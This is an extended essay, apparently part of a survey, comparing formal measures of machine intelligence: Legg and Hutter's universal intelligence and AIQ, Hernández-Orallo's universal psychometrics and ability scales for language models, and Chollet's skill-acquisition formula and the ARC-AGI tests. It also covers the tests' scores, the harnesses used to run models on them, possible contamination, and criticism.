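They tested most agents on 10,000 programs. In runs of 100,000 cycles, the agents ranked in the expected order. From worst to best, they were random behaviour, an agent that only tracked the average reward for each action, three versions of Q-learning, and MC-AIXI, a computable approximation of AIXI. MC-AIXI learned slowly, though, and lost its advantage in shorter runs. Changing the number of symbols on the machine's tape made no real difference to the results.

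The sample was also less skewed towards short programs than Hernández-Orallo and Dowe had feared. Programs of ten symbols or fewer made up almost 40% of it, but a substantial share had 20 or more, because long programs are numerous even though each one is unlikely. Still, a long program can define an easy environment, and Legg and Veness know only the length of one program that produces an environment, not the environment's true complexity.

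The ranking is encouraging but weak evidence that AIQ measures intelligence, because the winner was built to imitate the agent that $\Upsilon$ ranks first by definition, and no people took the test. A single run of 100,000 cycles would take a person more than four and a half days at four seconds an action. Legg and Veness suspect that Q-learning matched people in the other trial because algorithms are well suited to simple random patterns. People might do badly on AIQ for a similar reason, since many of its environments with programs of about 30 symbols looked incomprehensible even to Legg and Veness.

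### The Measure of All Minds

Insa-Cabrera and colleagues had suggested the name "universal psychometrics" for the wider study of people, animals and machines by common principles. Hernández-Orallo set out the programme in his book *The Measure of All Minds* (2017), which treats every task as an interactive machine that receives actions and returns observations and a result. An ordinary test question is then a very short interaction, so static and interactive tests fit into one theory.

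The book also gives a measure of difficulty, which Legg and Hutter had already distinguished from complexity. In 2010 Hernández-Orallo and Dowe had assumed that an environment with a low $K$ would look simple, while noting that Go has very simple rules and becomes more intricate the more one plays. In the book, difficulty is the effort of finding a solution, which for a task $\mu$ is roughly

$$d(\mu)=\min_{\pi}\left\{\ell(\pi)+\log_2 S(\pi,\mu)\right\}$$

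where $\pi$ ranges over the policies that do the task acceptably well, $\ell(\pi)$ is the length of the policy and $S$ is the number of steps it takes. This extends the C-test's measure from finding a pattern to finding a way of acting. By this measure, Go can be hard however short its rules are.

Hernández-Orallo infers abilities from patterns of results. If agents that do well on one group of tasks also tend to do well on another, the two groups may draw on the same ability. He also distinguishes generality from average performance. Suppose one agent solves every task up to difficulty 5 and none from 6 to 10, while another solves half the tasks at every level. Both average 50%, but the first is more general because it can do anything that is easy enough, while the second fails even some of the easiest tasks. In *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial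 intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo and four co-authors later measured generality by how sharply success falls as difficulty rises.

This improves on the single total that $\Upsilon$ gives, but the difficulty of a task still depends on the reference machine, because the length of a policy does. The tester must also decide what counts as acceptable performance, and for most realistic tasks nobody can find the shortest adequate policy. Chollet objects to the idea of a universal scale.

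Hernández-Orallo came to doubt that one test could serve every subject. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo had already separated the task, which must stay the same, from the interface, which has to suit the subject. They mention Kate Allatt, who had locked-in syndrome. People thought she was in a vegetative state until someone realised that she could spell out words by blinking. A fair interface must neither add nor hide information about the task, but many interfaces meet that condition, and people would score much better with a picture of the cells than with the same information as a string of characters. A test that assumes nothing about its subject also takes longer. Universal psychometrics can do without a universal test if different tests measure the same abilities on the same scales.

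### Ability scales for language models

Inferring abilities from patterns of results works reasonably well for people, because the population changes slowly. But adding a few new language models can change which abilities the analysis finds, so Hernández-Orallo's recent work defines the abilities in advance. The *ADELE technical blog* presents the method as a first attempt to apply the book's idea of basic capabilities shared by people, animals and machines.

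*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, including Hernández-Orallo, 2025), published in *Nature* in April 2026, describes 18 scales for rating questions. Eleven are cognitive, such as logical reasoning, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two measure how unusual a question is and how long it would take a competent person. Levels run from 0 to "5 or above". For example, a question about where a girl will look for a marble that someone has moved without her knowledge might be at level 4 for understanding other minds and level 0 for reasoning about quantities.

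The language model GPT-4o then rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks. Its ratings had an average correlation of 0.86 with the ratings five people agreed on. Others have begun to reuse the ratings, and *Scales++* (2025) uses 16 of the scales to choose smaller sets of test questions.

Fifteen language models answered the questions. A model's ability on a scale is the level at which it gets half the questions right, counting only questions that make no higher demand on any other scale. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, reached 4.3 for knowledge of natural science, with 62% of the relevant questions right. Repeating the hardest of those questions 500 times would pull its percentage below 40 but leave its ability at 4.3. The estimate also doesn't depend on which other models took the test. However, the scales no longer follow from a mathematical definition, because written descriptions and a language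 model's judgement have replaced program length.

Zhou and colleagues showed that the ratings predict results by training a simple classifier for each model to predict from a question's ratings whether the model would get it right. They measured accuracy as the chance that the classifier gives a higher probability of success to a randomly chosen question the model got right than to one it got wrong, where guessing gives 0.5. The average was 0.84 for new questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 for new tasks and 0.75 for new benchmarks. A fine-tuned language model that read the questions themselves also scored 0.84 on familiar tasks, but it scored 0.79 on new tasks and fell much further on new benchmarks. The classifier's drop on new benchmarks came mainly from reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

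The study relies almost entirely on static text questions. One of its scales covers learning and abstraction, but it rates the demands of a single question, so it can't show whether a model improves with feedback. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that few of their benchmarks involve "dynamic interaction or adaptive decision-making", and only about 300 questions test the understanding of other minds. The study also had too few very hard questions for the best models. OpenAI's o1, the strongest of the fifteen and old by the time *Nature* published the study, already got 84% right.

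These results count against the claim that useful measurement of a general system always requires interaction, because a set of static questions predicted performance on unfamiliar static questions fairly well. The held-out tasks were of the same kind as the rest, so the study did not test whether the same profile would predict how a model explores a new environment or recovers from a bad move. Zhou and colleagues regard better benchmark testing as a prerequisite for interactive and adaptive tests rather than a substitute for them.

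## Chollet: efficiency in acquiring new skills

Zhou and colleagues' scales describe what a model can already do. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) had argued that such skill is poor evidence of intelligence, because a developer can "buy" as much of it as the budget allows.

One way to make a program skilled at a task is to build in the answers, as Deep Blue's engineers did for chess and Sanghi and Dowe did for IQ tests. Another is to supply more training data. Chollet imagines a program that stores every situation it has met together with the right action, and copies the action from the most similar one when it meets a new situation. The program barely generalizes, but with enough samples it could master any video game. OpenAI Five, which beat top players at the video game Dota 2, had trained on 45,000 years of play. Once the public could play against it, ordinary players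 found reliable ways to beat it within days.

As with IQ tests, skill at chess is better evidence of intelligence in people than in machines, because people have to learn the game.

### The formula

Chollet distinguishes an intelligent system from the "skill program" it produces, attributing skill to the program and intelligence to the system. During training, the system responds to situations from a task and uses the feedback to revise its program. The finished program then responds to new situations on its own.

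He measures everything else against $S$, the shortest program that reaches the required skill in the new situations. $K(S)$ is its length, and $K(S \mid x)$ is the length of the shortest program that produces $S$ when $x$ is supplied free. The system's priors are the share of $S$ that it has before training starts:

$$P = \frac{K(S) - K(S \mid \text{system})}{K(S)}$$

Experience, $E$, is the sum of the relevant new information in the training data at each step, divided by $K(S)$. Information that a system fails to absorb counts again when the data repeat it, so a slow learner accumulates more experience than a fast one from the same lessons.

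Generalization difficulty compares $S$ with $B$, the shortest program that does as well as possible in training:

$$GD = \frac{K(S \mid B, \text{system})}{K(S)}$$

Chollet describes this as the share of the solution that $B$ and the system "explain", but the formula gives the share they leave unexplained. He must mean the formula, because he adds that a task has zero difficulty if $B$ already copes with the new situations.

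In Chollet's example, a system learns that the point −0.75 on a line is "false" and 0.15 is "true". A very short rule that fits both is "true if above zero", but it fails on the next point, −0.1, which is true. A longer program that stored both points and copied the label of the nearest one would have been right. Chollet concludes that the shortest program that fits past data may leave out information needed for future cases. Solomonoff induction partly avoids this problem because it gives longer programs less weight without discarding them.

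The intelligence of a system over a chosen scope of tasks is then

$$I = \operatorname*{Avg}_{T \in \text{scope}} \left[ \omega_T\, \theta_T \sum_{C} p_C\, \frac{GD}{P + E} \right]$$

where $\theta_T$ is the skill required on task $T$ and $\omega_T$ is the value the tester puts on reaching it. Each $C$ is a course of training that brings the system up to that skill, and $p_C$ is its probability. Training that fails adds nothing, so a system that learns the task only half the time loses half its marks.

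Suppose three systems always reach the same final skill on one task, and both that skill and its value are set at 1:

| System | Difficulty | Priors | Experience | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick learner | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Slow learner | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Pre-programmed system | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.05 |

A test of final skill would rank the systems equal. On Chollet's measure, priors lower the pre-programmed system's score in two ways, by raising the denominator and by limiting the numerator. If it starts with 90% of the solution, at most 10% is left to generalize.

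### Differences from universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter wanted a scale for every possible agent, but Chollet thinks a human frame of reference is "not only legitimate, it is necessary". He compares general intelligence with physical fitness. People who run well also tend to swim and throw well, so we can speak of general fitness, but no human body is fit for the surface of Venus. Human minds are specialised too. People are good at finding the shortest route through a small set of points, but worse than a very simple rule at finding the longest. They solve packing puzzles well in two dimensions, less well in three and hardly at all in four.

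Chollet has the better case here, at least for anyone building a test. The choice of reference machine also gives some tasks more weight than others, and that bias is much harder to see than the bias in a list of human tasks. Legg and Hutter have since considered giving more weight to tasks of human interest.

The theories also treat built-in knowledge differently. $\Upsilon$ has no penalty for it, so a big enough table of AIXI's actions can score almost as well as AIXI. Legg and Hutter rely on the breadth of environments instead, since no programmer could prepare answers for all of them. Chollet's measure penalises priors, but only those relevant to the task, so a memorised encyclopedia barely lowers a system's score on a puzzle where the encyclopedia is no help. Penalising priors makes sense when measuring how well a system learns, but less sense when measuring what it can do, since a trained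 doctor is more use to a patient than a gifted student.

The remaining dispute is whether efficiency belongs in the definition of intelligence. Several definitions, including Ray Kurzweil's, already mentioned limited resources by 2007, when Legg and Hutter called the addition "superfluous, or wrong". They argued that if limits on computing are a fact of nature, every real agent faces them, so the definition needn't mention them. If someone discovered a vastly more powerful kind of computer, it would be odd to call the resulting machines unintelligent because they used so much computation. Similarly, a rat that could learn and solve problems as well as a human would not be more intelligent than the human because its brain was smaller.

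That is a good argument against penalizing computation, but Chollet's formula penalizes only the use of information. He mentions computing, time, energy and risk as possible additions. Legg and Hutter also point out that $\Upsilon$ already favors fast learning from data, because an agent earns less reward while it is still working out what to do. Both theories would therefore rank the quick learner above the slow one. They differ on the pre-programmed system, which would probably come first under $\Upsilon$ because it would earn high rewards almost from the start.

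### The static ARC puzzles

Chollet's formalism allows as much interaction as Legg and Hutter's. The system gets feedback on its responses, and a response can change the situations that follow. But his first test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC, later called ARC-AGI-1), was static.

Chollet's Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) has 1,000 puzzles. Each shows about three pairs of coloured grids, and the subject must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The rule might be to complete a symmetrical pattern or extend a line until it bounces off an obstacle. The format resembles Raven's matrices, except that the subject has to draw the answer. Chollet had most of the puzzles made by hand, because anyone who worked out the program behind a generated test such as the C-test could pass it. The puzzles assume only what some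 psychologists call core knowledge, which people have from birth or soon after: objects, agents with goals, small numbers and basic geometry.

The subject originally had three attempts at each answer and learned only whether each attempt was right. Chollet considered this too limiting. He suggested letting the subject ask for new examples, propose answers and get feedback until it was reliably right, then scoring it by how much feedback it had needed. That would have been closer to his definition.

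The puzzles still remained difficult for AI for about five years. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded to run the tests, reports in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that the best entry in a 2020 contest solved about 20% of the private puzzles by brute-force search. In 2024 the best contest score was 53.5%, from systems that kept training during the test. Reasoning models then raised scores further. Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues (2026), in *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*, put the best score in early 2026 above 96%, at about $7 a puzzle. OpenAI's o3 had cost about $4,500 a puzzle a year or so earlier.

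Version 2, released in March 2025, kept the format but required more steps of reasoning. People took about five minutes per puzzle instead of 30 seconds, and the average test-taker solved 60%. In May 2025, Chollet and his colleagues reported in *ARC-AGI-2* that o3 scored 3%. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% in November 2026, according to ARC Prize figures that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Scores also rose quickly in the foundation's contest, where entries must run offline. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the winning score went from 24% in 2025 to 91.25% in December 2026.

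Some of that skill probably came from training on similar puzzles. The Foundation describes how a company could do this. A model invents puzzles of the same type, solves them, checks the answers and trains on the successful reasoning, perhaps millions of times. The Foundation believes that something like this has happened, by accident or design. When Google's Gemini 3 took the test, its reasoning used the correct ARC colour for each number, although nobody had told it the colour code or named the test. This is good evidence that the model had seen ARC data, but not that it had seen the private puzzles, and nobody knows how much the familiarity raised its score. Vahdati and colleagues could not separate better reasoning from contamination either, but they note that the 2025 contest winners needed hundreds of thousands of artificial examples to reach 24%.

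### Counting actions in ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small turn-based games. The agent sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or select a cell. It gets no instructions, so it has to discover the goal as well as the rules. Later levels require it to combine what it learned in earlier ones. The designers also checked that the games differed from one another, treating two as too similar if one program could play both and was less than half as long as two separate programs.

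An agent's score on a level depends on $h$, roughly the median number of actions taken by the people who finished it, and on $a$, the agent's own number:

$$\text{level score} = \min\left(1.15, \frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

An agent that takes twice as many actions as the human baseline gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the weights are 1 to 5, so an agent that matches the baseline on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores 6/15, or 40%. If it took twice as many actions on those three levels, it would score 10%. Beating the baseline earns a small bonus, which can offset a slow level but not an unfinished one.

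The score uses actions as a proxy for experience in Chollet's formula. It doesn't measure generalization difficulty, penalize the use of priors or count thinking between moves. The Foundation says that people can solve all the games, based on a test in which ten people tried each game and at least two had to finish it. An average person might well fail many of the games.

When the test came out, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. By July the best verified score was 7.78%, from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*). In November, according to ARC Prize figures that Mowshowitz quotes, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted to OpenAI's models. He reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup.

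The gap between Astra's two scores comes from the harness, the software that passes observations and actions between the game and the model. The foundation had good reason to distrust harnesses, since one built at Duke University raised Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1% on one game but left it at 0 on another. This suggests that its designers had supplied a strategy that suited only some games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) criticizes the official harness for discarding the model's earlier reasoning. Keeping that reasoning, and condensing long exchanges instead of cutting them off, tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score.

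ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports September results for both methods. GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of 6.2, scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, and 99.9% when an adapter also preserved its hidden reasoning. It used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, credits the software for the higher score. That seems unfair, because the adapter preserves the model's own work and adds no hints about the games. People also remember their reasoning between moves. The score with the adapter is the better estimate of what Astra can do, while the standard score is better for comparing it with Claude.

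### Criticism of the formula and the tests

Chollet's quantities are uncomputable, like $K$. In *On a measure of intelligence*, the computer scientist Yuri Gurevich (2024) adds that no computable function stays within a fixed distance of $K$, and that the choice of programming language can change generalization difficulty from almost 0 to almost 1. If a solution is 100 bits long and 1 bit is unexplained, the difficulty is 0.01. In a language that makes every program a million bits longer, the difficulty becomes 1,000,001/1,000,100, or about 0.9999.

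The extra million bits affect the final score just as badly. They cancel out of the numerators of priors and experience, which are differences between two lengths, but not out of the numerator of difficulty. If the solution in the worked case is 100 bits long, the slow learner and the pre-programmed system both score about 10,000, although one originally scored ten times as much as the other.

Gurevich grants that one could in principle choose a suitable language, and that the mathematics can still serve as motivation. Chollet asked only for a useful guide for research. That is a fair reply, but it means the formula doesn't support any particular ARC score, which is only as good as the design of the tests.

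Pretrained models raise a more practical problem. Chollet's formalism would count their training as priors, and nobody knows how much of it helps with a given puzzle. In 2019 Chollet acknowledged that measuring priors in full was generally impractical, and advised comparing only systems with similar priors. He also wrote that systems with more extensive priors than the test assumes should not take it. By that rule, a model trained on much of the internet should not be on the leaderboard. The Foundation tries to limit the advantage by keeping most of the games private, making them unlike the public ones and excluding systems specially prepared for the test. But it can't inspect a company's training data, so it can't rule out that a model has practised on thousands of similar games.

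Chollet acknowledges that the choice of scope and task values is subjective. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, treats skill acquisition as one of several incompatible units for defining artificial general intelligence (AGI), so a system can qualify under one definition but not another. Leslie Valiant, a computer scientist whom Gurevich consulted, asked what real-world phenomenon Chollet's model describes. Chollet doesn't claim to have the one true definition, but interpreting his tests still requires an answer to Valiant's question, because a high score may reflect only an aptitude for puzzles on coloured grids.

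Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, calls the model's results impressive but not proof of AGI, and says the key question is how robust its ability is. Chollet had raised a similar doubt. He compared his hopes for ARC with earlier hopes that chess programs would lead to general intelligence, and called for studies of whether ARC scores predict success elsewhere.

The Foundation replies that progress on the first two versions signalled the arrival of reasoning models and then of useful coding agents. The timing fits, but scores on many other benchmarks rose in the same period. In one case, a low score was also clearly misleading. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol had already solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding problem in mathematics, when it was scoring less than 8% on ARC-AGI-3.
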